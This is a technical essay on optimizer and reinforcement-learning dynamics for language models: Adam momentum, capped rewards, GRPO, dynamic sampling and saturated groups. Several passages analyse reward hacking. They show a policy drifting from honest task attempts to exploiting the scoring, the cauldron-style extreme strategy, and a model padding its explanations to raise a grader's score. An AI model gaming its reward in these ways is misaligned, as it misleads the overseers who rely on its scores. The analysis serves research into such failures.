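Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients, called momentum, and a running average v of their squares. Ignoring the small constant ε, each step moves a weight by η·m/√v, where η is the learning rate. With common settings, a step with zero gradient multiplies m by 0.9 and v by 0.999.

When gradients vanish, the weights therefore keep moving for a short time. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) notes that Adam keeps applying updates between rare gradients although it has received no new information. After 44 steps with zero gradient, less than 1% of an old gradient remains in m, and the total movement after the gradients vanish is about nine times the last step before they vanished.

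A gradient that follows a long run of near-zero gradients has a larger effect. If v has decayed to almost nothing, a new gradient g makes m equal to 0.1g and v equal to 0.001g², so the step is about 3.2 times the learning rate (0.1/√0.001). *Adam* (2014), which introduced the optimizer, gives this as the upper limit on the step size when the gradient was zero at every earlier step. The size of g cancels out as long as it is well above ε. Momentum keeps moving the weight in later steps, so one such gradient moves it by about 32 times the learning rate in total.

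This requires a very long run of zero gradients, however. If earlier gradients were as large as the new one, v takes about 10,000 zero-gradient steps to decay enough. After 150 such steps, the new gradient moves the weight by only about a tenth of the learning rate. This matters for reinforcement learning, where a rare failure can restart the updates, but many runs last only a few hundred steps.

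Two papers on language models attribute damage under a weak learning signal to the optimizer. The models in both papers nearly always fail, but a group of rollouts that all fail gives Adam the same zero gradient as a group that all succeed. Yang (2026), in *ANCORA*, trained a model to write and solve formally verified programming problems. Yang suggests that the few groups with mixed results give noisy updates, which momentum carries through later groups that have no signal, and calls this a plausible mechanism, not a proof. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, describe a coding model whose success rate on single attempts fell from 8.5% at step 50 to 2% at step 200. They say that leftover momentum and weight decay degraded its abilities after the gradient vanished, but they did not measure either effect separately.

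Their explanation is doubtful. Without new gradients, momentum would have run out within 44 steps. Weight decay shrinks the weights at each step by the learning rate times the decay setting. Their reinforcement learning used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and if it kept the decay setting of 0.001 from the preceding fine-tuning, each step would shrink the weights by one part in a billion, a change so small that even 32-bit arithmetic rounds it away. The default setting in the grokking experiments shrank them by one part in a thousand per step, a million times faster. The gradient had not fully vanished, either. At a 2% success rate, about 15% of groups of eight rollouts still contain a success, and noisy updates from those groups, as Yang describes, seem a likelier cause.

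The optimizer also influences where a slow drift leads. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025) showed that Adam with label noise drifts over about η^(−2) steps, as SGD does, but lowers the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries instead of the trace. Both quantities are smallest at (1, 1) in the two-weight model, but in other models Adam's can favor solutions with more weights near zero. Adam recovered a sparse rule from less data than SGD in one linear model but had no advantage in deep matrix factorization. The proof ignores weight decay and assumes that v averages over a longer period as the learning rate shrinks.

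In that theory, momentum does not change where the weights end up, whereas Damian and colleagues found that momentum of 0.9 makes the curvature penalty ten times stronger. The two results are compatible because Damian and colleagues add up past gradients instead of averaging them, which has much the same effect as a learning rate ten times larger.

### Drift or random walk in trained networks

A steady drift moves a distance proportional to the number of steps, while a random walk typically ends up at a distance from its start proportional to the square root of that number. With 100 times as many steps, a drift goes 100 times as far and a random walk typically goes 10 times as far.

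Real networks fit neither pattern neatly. *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021) resumed training on image networks whose performance had already converged and found that the weights kept moving away from their earlier positions. *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks* (2020) found that weights spread faster than a random walk early in training and slower than one later on. Much of the late movement therefore seems to reverse earlier movement. A slow drift could still be present, since this kind of measurement mostly picks up the larger random motion.

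In language models, the data supply something like label noise. The same words can have several continuations, so even a perfect predictor gets a nonzero gradient from each batch. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) proved in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* that SGD then favors flatter solutions, even when no artificial noise is added. They also trained models on artificial text whose lowest possible loss they could calculate. Accuracy on downstream tasks kept rising after the loss had converged close to that minimum, and among models with equal loss, the flatter ones did better. They used AdamW to train the models, so weight decay may also have contributed.

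In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) measured how far the weights moved in models trained on real text. Over stretches of 30,000 to 1 million pretraining steps, they moved by more than a third of their total length. Yet this changed the models' predictions on ordinary prose about as much as a random change of the same size would have. Most of the movement was apparently accumulated noise, but the loss had not reached its minimum, so the movement could also include a small useful drift.

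Reinforcement learning moves the weights much less, but the movement is more directed. Shiromani found that it changed the weights of several released models by only about 0.05 to 0.15% of their length, yet these changes had hundreds of times the effect of random changes of the same size. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most weights, and the log-probabilities of most tokens, changed almost linearly during training with verifiable rewards. This suggests drift, though a straight line can also fit a random walk fairly well.

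The movement seems to slow in longer runs. *PRISM* (2026) tracked two model families over 960 steps of reinforcement learning. In one, the attention layers had covered 80% of their final distance by step 400. A constant drift would have covered 42% by then, and a random walk about 65%. Benchmark scores also rose fastest early on, so the weights slowed as the models learned less.

Rounding can stop a weak drift. In fine-tuning experiments on a model with half a billion parameters, Shiromani stored the weights only in bf16, without a more precise copy. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, 99% of the weights never moved, because each update was too small to change the stored number. This may help explain why reinforcement learning often changed only 5 to 20% of a model's weights in earlier measurements cited in *Do We Need Adam?* (2026).

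## A policy with two answers and a capped reward

A classifier's training data contain the right answer, so cross-entropy can push toward it at every step. In reinforcement learning, the trainer scores only answers that the policy samples. The smallest such problem has one prompt and two possible answers, so we can easily calculate whether a capped reward stops the push.

*Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* (Turner and Einhorn, 2023) uses the prompt "We had a", which a policy can complete with "wedding" for a reward of 1 or "party" for a reward of 0.5. The policy starts with equal odds of choosing either word, and the baseline, a value estimate, starts at 0. After each sample, the trainer adds the word's advantage, its reward minus the baseline, to the word's logit, then sets the baseline to that reward.

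If the policy samples "wedding" first, the advantage is 1, so the probability of "wedding" rises to 73% and the value estimate becomes 1. If "party" comes next, its reward of 0.5 is 0.5 below the estimate, so its logit drops by 0.5, the probability of "wedding" rises to 82%, and the estimate falls to 0.5. A second "party" then changes nothing. The next "wedding" has an advantage of 0.5, which raises its probability to 88%. From then on, every switch to "party" and back widens the gap between the two logits by 1, although the rewards stay the same. Turner and Einhorn object that one kind of rewarded event can produce an unlimited amount of reinforcement.

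The gap widens ever more slowly, however, because the policy samples "party" less often as the gap grows. At a gap of g, the probability of "party" is about e^(−g), so the gap grows roughly like the logarithm of the number of samples. Reaching 99.9% probability on the other answer takes on the order of a thousand samples, and each further unit of gap takes about 2.7 times as many samples as the one before.

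### An advantage that runs out

Turner and Einhorn propose an action-conditioned advantage, which subtracts an estimate of the sampled word's own reward instead of the policy's average reward. The first time the policy samples "wedding", that word's logit rises by 1, and the first time it samples "party", that word's logit rises by 0.5. Both reward estimates are then correct, so every later advantage is zero. The final gap between the two logits is 0.5, which gives "wedding" a probability of 62%.

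The stopping point depends on how fast the estimates update. If each estimate moves a fraction α of the way toward the observed reward, the total added to a logit is the reward divided by α. With α = 0.1, the gap between the logits would stop growing at 5, which would give "wedding" a probability of 99.3%.

This policy never becomes optimal, which is a problem when one of the answers is dangerous. A reader of the post gave the example of a robot that earns 0.1 for shelving a box and −10 for potentially injuring a coworker. From even odds and with α = 1, the gap stops at 10.1, so the robot would choose the dangerous action about once in 24,000 attempts no matter how long it trained. In reply to a similar objection, Turner wrote that a model can learn to reason correctly without unlimited reinforcement. The limit can also be very high. If an exploit earns 100 and the intended behavior earns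 10, the variant still adds 90 to the gap.

Einhorn tested the action-conditioned variant on a three-layer transformer with two tokens, "cooperate" and "defect". The model played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with payoffs that made alternating between the two moves the best strategy. Under PPO, the model quickly learned to alternate and then did so with a probability near 1. Under the action-conditioned variant, the probability of alternating rose above 0.9 and then fell to about 0.7 on average over ten trials of 10,000 epochs.

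The model did not collapse onto one strategy, but it didn't reliably settle at the predicted mixture. Results differed between trials. After a run with other payoffs, Turner and Einhorn suspected that the probabilities were slowly drifting toward equality, which would undo what the model had learned from the reward. The outcome also depended on details such as whether the trainer rescaled the advantages.

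Turner had worked on the idea because he thought training on human feedback caused mode collapse, the loss of variety in language models' outputs. By the time he published the post, other evidence had led him to think this training was less responsible, though he still thought the analysis held under its assumptions. Later papers again attribute mode collapse to the training objective. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward itself concentrates a policy on few outcomes, so weak exploration does not fully explain the collapse. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that even with a KL penalty, the optimal policy is often collapsed, for example when the penalty is weak and correct answers earn equal rewards. Neither argument shows how much of the collapse in released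 models came from human feedback.

### The push on the success logit

Another reader objected that the jumping value estimate did not make the logit grow. Turner answered that it did in his example, but an exact calculation supports the reader's objection.

Let the right answer earn 1 and the wrong answer 0. Write p for the probability of the right answer and z for its logit, log(p/(1 − p)). The expected reward is p, and its slope with respect to z is p(1 − p). Policy gradient with very small steps therefore follows

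dz/dt = p(1 − p),

where t is the number of steps times the step size. The value estimate does not appear, because subtracting a baseline that is the same for both answers leaves the average update unchanged. Once p is close to 1, the push is about e^(−z) and z grows like log t, as under cross-entropy. At t = 1,000, both methods have raised p to about 99.9%. With "wedding" and "party", the push is half as strong because the rewards differ by only 0.5.

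So capping the reward does not stop the training pressure, just as capping utility did not stop the agent in Yudkowsky's cauldron example. In the two-answer problem, however, the pressure only makes the policy more confident in the right answer.

Policy gradient differs from cross-entropy mainly when the policy usually fails. Cross-entropy pushes z with a force of 1 − p, which is then close to 1, while policy gradient pushes with a force of p(1 − p), which is close to 0. With policy gradient, raising p from 0.1% to 50% takes about 1,013 units of time, the same as raising it from 50% to 99.9%. Cross-entropy takes about 8 units for the first stretch and 1,005 for the second.

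*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* proves that the slowdown near the maximum reward is unavoidable for this method. With K possible answers, exact gradients, equal starting probabilities and a step size of 0.4, the average reward after t steps falls short of the maximum by at most 5K²/t and, for large t, by at least Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the difference between the best and second-best rewards. For one right and one wrong answer, these bounds are 20/t and 1/(6t). With the paper's step size and a separate logit for each answer, the equation above gives a shortfall of about 1.25/t.

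### What sampling and entropy change

In practice the trainer estimates the gradient from samples. If p is 99.9% and the trainer subtracts the expected reward as a baseline, a sampled success moves z by only a millionth of the step size, while a failure moves it by almost the full step size. Failures are one sample in a thousand but account for 99.9% of the average push, so z barely moves in a run that samples no failures.

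Without a baseline, the average update to z is the same, but all of it comes from successes. Each success moves z by a thousandth of the step size, and a failure doesn't move z because its reward is 0. So two runs with equal rewards and equal expected gradients can look very different over a few hundred late updates.

*A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) analyzes the version without a baseline. If the learning rate is small enough, the total reward that the policy misses over n samples grows only in proportion to log n when the other quantities stay fixed, as one would expect if the chance of failure shrinks like 1/t. With high probability, the logits stay within a range of order log n despite sampling noise. However, the guarantee requires a very small learning rate, below about 0.001 for the two-answer problem with 1,000 samples.

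An entropy bonus gives z a finite target. It adds τ times the policy's entropy to the expected reward, and the push becomes

dz/dt = p(1 − p)(1 − τz).

This is zero at z = 1/τ. For any number of answers, *On the Global Convergence Rates* shows that the optimal policy is the softmax of the rewards divided by τ, and that the combined objective's distance from its best value shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. If the policy starts at even odds, Turner and Einhorn's variant stops at the same point as an entropy bonus with τ = α.

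Whether the target matters in a real run depends on τ. At τ = 0.2, z stops at 5, a success rate of 99.3%. At τ = 0.01, the target is z = 100, which no run would reach, and the bonus weakens the push by only 7% when the policy succeeds 99.9% of the time.

### How the advantage sets the pace

Trainers often rescale advantages to make updates less noisy. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that with right-or-wrong rewards, this rescaling also makes training maximize some increasing function h(p) instead of p. The gradient with respect to z is then the slope of h times p(1 − p).

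Using the reward as the advantage gives h(p) = p. Some trainers discard failures and average the update over the successes. This amounts to dividing by p and gives log p. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(p(1 − p)), which gives 2 arcsin √p. Dividing by the variance instead gives the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which is z. The last two columns of the table follow from solving each equation for z.

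| Advantage | h(p) | Push on z | z at large t | Time from 99.9% to 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward itself | p | p(1 − p) | log t | 9,000 |
| Average over successes | log p | 1 − p | log t | 9,000 |
| Divided by standard deviation (GRPO) | 2 arcsin √p | √(p(1 − p)) | 2 log t | 137 |
| Divided by variance | log(p/(1 − p)) | 1 | t | 2.3 |

All four functions are highest at p = 1. A model flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly therefore has the same best policy under all four, and with a single prompt the four problems are equivalent. Davis and Recht compare choosing among the functions to choosing between logistic and hinge loss for classifiers, and see no general reason to prefer any of them over p itself.

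The choice greatly affects residual pressure, however. At a success rate of 99.9%, the push is 0.001 in the first two rows, 0.032 for GRPO and 1 in the last row, where it never weakens. The table assumes the trainer knows p exactly. With a finite number of rollouts per prompt, growth in the last two rows eventually slows to log t, because a group without a failure produces no update.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, simulated 6,000 prompts, each with its own two-answer policy. They took the starting success rates from a real mathematics dataset and trained for 150 steps with eight rollouts per prompt. Among the quarter of prompts that started hardest, the average success rate reached 0.99 with division by the standard deviation and 0.88 without it.

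Prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% received 17.0% of the total push with the division and 14.3% without it. Applying the formulas for very large groups to the dataset's success rates gives 24.7% with the division and 13.9% without it. Small groups therefore removed most of the extra pressure that the division would otherwise put on very easy and very hard prompts.

The second row of the table has also become a practical method. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides advantages by the average reward of a prompt's rollouts. The method rests on the expansion

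log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

Ordinary reinforcement learning follows only the first term, while this method includes more of the later terms as the number of rollouts increases. On a prompt that the policy nearly always fails, N rollouts can make the expected update up to about N times larger than in ordinary reinforcement learning. Near a success rate of 100%, the later terms have almost no slope, so the method speeds up learning on hard prompts without adding much pressure on solved ones.

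### When the plateau is below the ceiling

In the cases so far, a policy could raise its average reward only by failing less often. A policy's reward can also level off while it uses a strategy that earns less than the maximum, even though another available strategy earns more. The reward curve may look just as flat, but the remaining training pressure can then change what the policy does.

The research group Geodesic illustrates this with a policy that can fail, attempt a task honestly or exploit the scoring. The policy can solve only 80% of the tasks, so honest attempts earn 0.8 on average, while the exploit always earns 1. If honest attempts and exploits start out equally likely, training with the exact policy gradient leads to the exploit. If the exploit starts out much rarer, the policy first learns to attempt the task honestly, but it switches to the exploit with enough further training.

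The two-answer equation shows how long the switch takes. Let q be the probability of the exploit. Once outright failures are negligible, the push on the exploit's logit is the difference in reward times q(1 − q), here 0.2q(1 − q). Starting from q = 0.1%, the exploit reaches 50% at about t = 5,060. At t = 4,000 its share is still only 0.5% and the average reward is 0.801. The reward curve therefore has a long plateau at 0.8 and then a fairly abrupt rise, although the push toward the exploit is present throughout.

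None of this can happen until the policy samples the exploit. If the exploit's starting probability is one in a billion, a run with a million rollouts will almost certainly never sample it. Chance can also make the switch happen sooner. In Geodesic's simulations with small batches and large steps, some starting points that led to honest behavior under exact gradients ended in the exploit because the policy sampled it early.

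The difference in reward matters just as much as the starting probability. Suppose honest attempts succeed 99.9% of the time and an extreme strategy, like the cauldron agent's repeated refilling, always succeeds, so the difference is 0.001. The extreme strategy's probability then takes until about t = 1,000,000 to rise from 0.1% to 50%. That is a thousand times longer than plain policy gradient takes to go from 50% to 99.9% success.

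The average of 0.8 also combines two kinds of task. On the tasks that the model can solve, honesty and the exploit both earn 1, so neither has an advantage. All of the pressure toward the exploit comes from the 20% of tasks where an honest attempt fails. A policy that could tell the two kinds apart might exploit the scoring only on the hard tasks. But in a language model the same weights handle all the tasks, so the habit could spread to the easier ones. Geodesic's model has only one task, so it cannot show which would happen.

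The factor q(1 − q) delays good strategies as well as bad ones. In an example from *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, three answers earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy starts with 94% probability on the worst. If the best answer starts at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the policy is close to optimal after 100 steps. If those two probabilities are swapped, the policy first moves to the second-best answer and takes more than 7,000 steps to leave it. Its average reward during that time is close to 0.9, which could easily be mistaken for the highest it can achieve.

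Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that, for a broader class of softmax policies, answers with a mediocre reward can delay training for an arbitrarily long time. Giving such answers less than their true reward can therefore speed up learning. For the same reason, partial credit can slow training when the policy starts out noticeably more likely to produce partly correct answers than fully correct ones.

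They also prove that, even with exact gradients, errors in the reward hardly matter if they affect only answers that are rare at the start. The guarantee covers a fixed length of training, and for longer runs the answers must be exponentially rarer. A rare exploit can therefore be harmless in a short run but take over in a long one.

### When rewards hardly vary

In the right-or-wrong problem, the push p(1 − p) is also the variance of the reward. This is the simplest case of Razin and colleagues' result that gradients are small when rewards hardly vary.

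To check that the problem was not just bad luck in sampling, they pretrained small image and text classifiers to spread probability over several labels for each example. Then, for some examples, they rewarded a label outside that set. Because there were few labels, they could compute the exact gradient instead of sampling. Policy gradient still failed to reach a high reward on these examples in a reasonable time, while cross-entropy training did so quickly.

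For a simplified linear model, Razin and colleagues also proved that policy gradient takes time at least on the order of 1/σ², where σ is the starting standard deviation of the reward, while supervised training takes at most on the order of log(1/σ). The two-answer policy fits this pattern. At a starting success rate of 0.1%, 1/σ² is about 1,000, close to the time of 1,013 that policy gradient takes to reach even odds.

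The effect also appeared in language models. On NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about passages of text, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward variation and how much its reward changed was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for supervised training. Higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and entropy bonuses did not improve the training reward, but a short initial round of supervised training did. Using 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the usual steps, it let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached after the full supervised phase.

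Those few examples made better answers likely enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen them. The same could happen with an exploit. If later training on other data made a previously negligible exploit more common, reinforcement learning would start to push a policy that had been stable at 0.8 toward 1.

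## Group-relative training when every sample succeeds

GRPO estimates a policy's success rate from a small group of rollouts, often eight or sixteen.

For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / (std(r) + δ),

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Eight successes give eight zeros, because every numerator is 0, and so do eight failures.

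If one of the eight samples fails, the mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the failure gets an advantage of −2.65 and each success gets +0.38. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the general rule for right-or-wrong rewards: each success gets an advantage equal to the square root of the ratio of failures to successes. Trainers that don't divide by the standard deviation give the failure −0.875 and each success +0.125.

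### A push that becomes rare

A lone failure in a group of eight gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the policy succeeds 90% or 99.99% of the time. The success rate p affects how often failures appear, since a group of eight contains at least one with probability 1 − p⁸.

| Success rate | Groups of eight with a failure | Push on the success logit if the trainer knew p | Push with groups of eight |
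|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 57% | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 99% | 7.7% | 0.099 | 0.026 |
| 99.9% | 0.8% | 0.032 | 0.0026 |
| 99.99% | 0.08% | 0.010 | 0.00026 |

The last column follows from a formula that Davis and Recht derived for finite groups. For any one rollout, the outcomes of the other seven determine the advantage it would get for succeeding and the advantage it would get for failing. The expected push is p(1 − p) times the average difference between these two advantages. Near p = 1, the other seven nearly always succeed, so the rollout gets 0 for succeeding and −2.65 for failing, and the push is about 2.65(1 − p).

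In the idealized version of GRPO, where the trainer knows the success probability p, the success logit grows like 2 log t. With groups of eight, growth slows to log t once most groups contain no failure, and raising the success rate from 99.9% to 99.99% takes about 3,400 units of time instead of 137. Larger groups delay the slowdown but do not prevent it. Dividing by the standard deviation about triples the late training pressure, but the pressure still fades at the same rate.

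For a single prompt with a 99.9% success rate, about one group in 125 contains a failure. That group produces a full-sized update, which Adam may enlarge further after a long enough run of zero gradients. In a batch of 512 different prompts at that success rate, about four groups contain a failure, so the batch keeps producing small updates long after most of its groups have stopped contributing to the gradient.

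### How many groups are empty

In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) analyzed the log of an ordinary GRPO run with groups of eight on MATH, a set of competition problems. Of 16,882 training steps, 9,922 (58.77%) produced zero-variance groups. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.0% in the middle and 61.8% late.

This count includes groups in which every rollout fails, so it does not measure saturation. About 59% of groups would be empty whether every prompt had a success rate of 93.6% or 6.4%. The increase over the run probably comes from newly solved prompts, since a model that is learning should fail completely on fewer prompts over time. However, the log doesn't separate groups in which every rollout succeeds from those in which every rollout fails.

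*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports all-wrong and all-correct groups separately for a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. In that model's training, 24.8% of groups were all wrong and 15.2% were all correct. Across six models, the two kinds together made up between 28% and 45% of groups, with the lowest share in the largest model. The training problems had medium difficulty, and an easier set would shift the balance toward all-correct groups.

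They also found that runs with many empty groups in the first 100 steps tended to end with lower accuracy. The empty groups may not have caused this, because a weak model on hard problems will have both many empty groups and low accuracy.

### Replacing solved prompts

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and academic partners, replaces groups of responses that are all right or all wrong. The trainer samples 16 responses to each prompt, discards the prompts that produce such groups, and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of 512 prompts. The recipe's designers added this step, called dynamic sampling, because the share of prompts with perfect accuracy kept growing during training. It was the last of several changes, and it raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42% to 50%. Dynamic sampling has since become a routine option,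 and NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL* describes a single setting that turns it on.

Dynamic sampling changes how training pressure fades as the success rate rises. Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Learning from Hard Prompts* that it multiplies the average advantage of a correct rollout by 1/(1 − p^(G−1)), where p is the success rate and G is the group size. With groups of eight, the factor is 15 at a success rate of 99% and 143 at 99.9%. The average advantage of an incorrect rollout hardly changes at these rates, because a rare failure's group nearly always contains successes too, so the trainer keeps it.

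In the two-answer problem, a kept group with one failure pushes the success logit by about 0.33, however rare failures have become. The logit therefore grows linearly with the number of updates, but still only logarithmically with the number of rollouts, because finding one failure takes about 1,000 rollouts at a 99.9% success rate and 10,000 at 99.99%.

A real run would rarely go that far on solved prompts, since prompts the model solves less reliably fill the batch first. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that DAPO's rule biases training toward a narrow band of medium-difficulty problems. Even so, the extra sampling takes a lot of compute. The *Confucius3-Math* (2025) team generated three to nine times as many samples per batch, and started saving surplus groups for the next batch. In a smaller comparison, He and colleagues measured 1.8 times the usual number of rollouts.

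Some methods also rescale advantages a second time, across the whole batch, which can partly offset the weakening training signal without extra samples. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) derives that if only M of B groups contain both successes and failures, this rescaling multiplies their advantages by √(B/M). With 5 such groups out of 512, the factor is about 10.

Replacing solved prompts does not always help. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), accuracy peaked around step 75, after which the model did worse with dynamic sampling than without it. The paper argues that dynamic sampling can remove a prompt's good answers and leave only inferior ones to compare. This explanation does not fit DAPO's rule, which keeps or drops whole groups of answers.

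Errors in the answer checker are a more plausible danger. If the checker wrongly rejects one correct answer in a thousand, then once the policy always answers correctly, every group with a "failure" contains a checking error, and dynamic sampling fills the batch with those groups. The effects of random errors cancel on average, but if the checker consistently rejects one way of writing the answer, the effects add up and train the policy to stop using it. DAPO reduces this risk by rewriting its problems so that every answer is an integer.

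### Putting failures back into solved groups

*Save Your Saturated Data* tested how much a model can still learn from solved problems alone. It trained two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on about 4,300 MATH problems, keeping only those that the model had solved in all eight attempts before training.

Plain GRPO still changed the models. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's average score over eight benchmarks rose from 28.15 to 28.93, and the 4-billion-parameter model's rose from 35.76 to 38.74. The larger model's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 13% to 27%, but its accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 39% to 31%.

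A model can succeed eight times in a row on a problem it does not always solve. If its true success rate is 95%, this happens about two times out of three, and about a third of its later groups of eight contain a failure. Those failures probably caused the models to change. Although the training problems looked saturated, the remaining pressure was enough to change the models' behavior on other tasks, in both good and bad ways.

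The most effective intervention tested adds failures on purpose. When a group is all correct, the trainer prompts the current model to write incorrect solutions to the same problem and replaces two of the eight samples with them. Each of these failures gets an advantage of −1.73, and each of the six successes gets +0.58. This method raised the two averages to 31.53 and 41.22. In the two-answer problem, it would push the success logit by about 0.43 per group even if the policy never failed on its own, so the cap on the reward would no longer weaken the push.

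The effect of adding failures depends on what they contain. When the failures were correct solutions with only the final answer changed, the larger model's average fell to 33.38, below its score before training, and its AIME 2025 accuracy fell to 4%. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so these updates penalized sound reasoning along with the altered answer.

In *Too Correct to Learn*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) produced failures by sampling half of each group of 16 rollouts less predictably. After the first five tokens of these eight exploratory rollouts, the trainer chooses each token uniformly from the model's five most likely, excluding any with a probability below 3%. The other eight use ordinary sampling. If all eight ordinary rollouts succeed and two of the exploratory ones fail, the group's reward variance is 0.109, and every rollout gets a nonzero advantage.

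The method makes groups of 16 correct answers less common. With a right-or-wrong reward, such a group still has zero variance and gives every answer an advantage of zero, however differently the trainer sampled the answers. The paper is therefore wrong to present the method as a guarantee that the variance stays above zero, and to suggest that the contrast between the two halves provides a signal even when all 16 answers are correct.

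Training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MATH this way raised its AIME 2025 accuracy to 41.7%, compared with 26.6% for GRPO. On a harder training set, where fewer groups were saturated, the gain was only 1.9 points. *Save Your Saturated Data* tested the same method on fully saturated problems. It beat GRPO with the smaller Qwen3 model but did worse with the 4-billion-parameter one (36.79 against 38.74) and with a Llama model (an average of 17.35 against 24.97).

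Both methods penalize mistakes that the policy would rarely or never make under ordinary sampling. The trainer creates this pressure, and the policy's success rate does not limit it.

### Reinforcing every correct answer

A trainer can also get a training signal from solved groups by treating them as if they contained failures. *Save Your Saturated Data* tried adding imaginary rewards of 0 when computing a group's mean and standard deviation, so that every real success counts as better than average. Similarly, He and colleagues add imaginary rewards between 0 and 1. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Train Less, Learn More*, replace the observed success rate with a smoothed estimate, which is 0.9 instead of 1 for eight successes out of eight.

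In the two-answer problem, a success with a positive advantage a raises the success logit by a(1 − p). This update shrinks as p approaches 1, as quickly as in plain policy gradient, but it comes from every group instead of only a few. It carries no information about what separates good rollouts from bad ones, and only makes the policy more likely to repeat the correct answers it already gives.

The results are mixed. Adding imaginary zeros helped the smaller Qwen3 model, but five variants on the larger one averaged between 32.4 and 36.6, below GRPO's 38.74. He et al. applied their method to all-correct groups alone and raised accuracy on MATH from 58.6% to 60.8%, with a spread of about 1.5 points between runs. Applying it only to all-wrong groups brought twice the gain. Their runs also had some unexplained problem, since training with the full method lowered the same model's score on grade-school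 mathematics from 80.2% to 59.3%.

Yu and colleagues' method compares the current probability of each token in a rollout with its probability under the reference model. In an all-correct group, tokens whose probability has risen more than average get a positive advantage, and the others get a negative one. Updates from solved prompts therefore extend the changes training has already made, whether or not those changes contributed to the successes. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 18.1% to 22.9% for a 3-billion-parameter model, but the method also changes how mixed groups are treated, so solved prompts may account for little of the gain.

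### Ranking the correct answers

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, give the policy something else to improve once its answers are right. Their training has two stages. The first awards partial credit on hard problems by splitting them into sub-questions. The second grades the reasoning of solutions that reach the correct answer. A wrong answer earns 0. For a right one, a fixed language model sorts the steps into useful, mechanical, redundant, backtracking and erroneous, and the reward is

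(share of useful steps) × (penalty factor for the other four kinds) × 1/(1 + α log(N + 1)),

where N is the number of steps and α sets how strongly the reward favors short solutions. Eight correct rollouts now nearly always earn eight different rewards.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so even tiny differences get full weight. If four correct rollouts score 0.30 and the other four 0.31, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if four had failed and four had succeeded. The push toward better-rated reasoning is therefore strong from the start and weakens only when the rollouts' scores are almost identical.

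On one training set, average accuracy was 55.80% with plain GRPO, 65.86% after the first stage and 66.35% after the second, so nearly all of the improvement came from the partial credit on hard problems. The second stage mainly changed how the model reasoned. The share of useful steps rose from 61% to 65%, and answers became 16% shorter. On one half of AIME 2025, the number of problems that the model solved at least once in 128 attempts fell from 14 to 12 out of 15. These changes came from a new reward that is far from its maximum.

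The new reward gives its highest possible score to a correct solution with a single step that the grading model considers useful. The trained model stayed far from that extreme. In one variant, Liu and colleagues removed the share of useful steps from the formula, which left a reward for avoiding bad steps and being brief. Answers shrank from 6,948 tokens at the start of the stage to 4,281, and accuracy dropped from 65.86% to 58.81%, although wrong answers still earned nothing.

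### Whether a capped reward ends training

A capped reward stops training on its own only if the training setup allows it. Engineers consider groups of equal rewards wasted computation and have many ways to eliminate them. The reward curve alone is not enough to tell which of these methods a run uses. The argument about extreme solutions also depends on the direction in which the restored training pressure pushes the model.

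Dynamic sampling restores the original reward's pressure toward fewer failures. Under plain policy gradient, an extreme strategy that always succeeds took until about t = 1,000,000 to rise from 0.1% to 50% against honest attempts that fail once in a thousand. The same calculation gives about 380,000 for GRPO with groups of eight. It gives only about 3,000 if the trainer discards groups whose rewards are all equal and keeps sampling, because every remaining update contains a failed honest attempt.

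With one group per update and a step size of 1, both versions of GRPO need about three million rollouts. Dynamic sampling therefore does not make the extreme strategy more attractive, but it removes the protection that a fixed budget of updates would otherwise give. The calculation also assumes that the policy already uses the extreme strategy occasionally and that no harder prompts compete for places in the batch.

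Dynamic sampling has little effect on behavior that the reward ignores. In the access-control run whose reward was 1.000, it would have filled the batches with the few groups that contained a wrong decision. This would have reinforced faithful explanations only to the extent that unfaithful ones accompanied wrong decisions more often.

Rewarding the quality of the explanation would have affected faithfulness directly. It would also have left a score that could still rise during training, and the same model padded its explanations with irrelevant features when its score could still rise.

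## Loss of variety among equally rewarded answers

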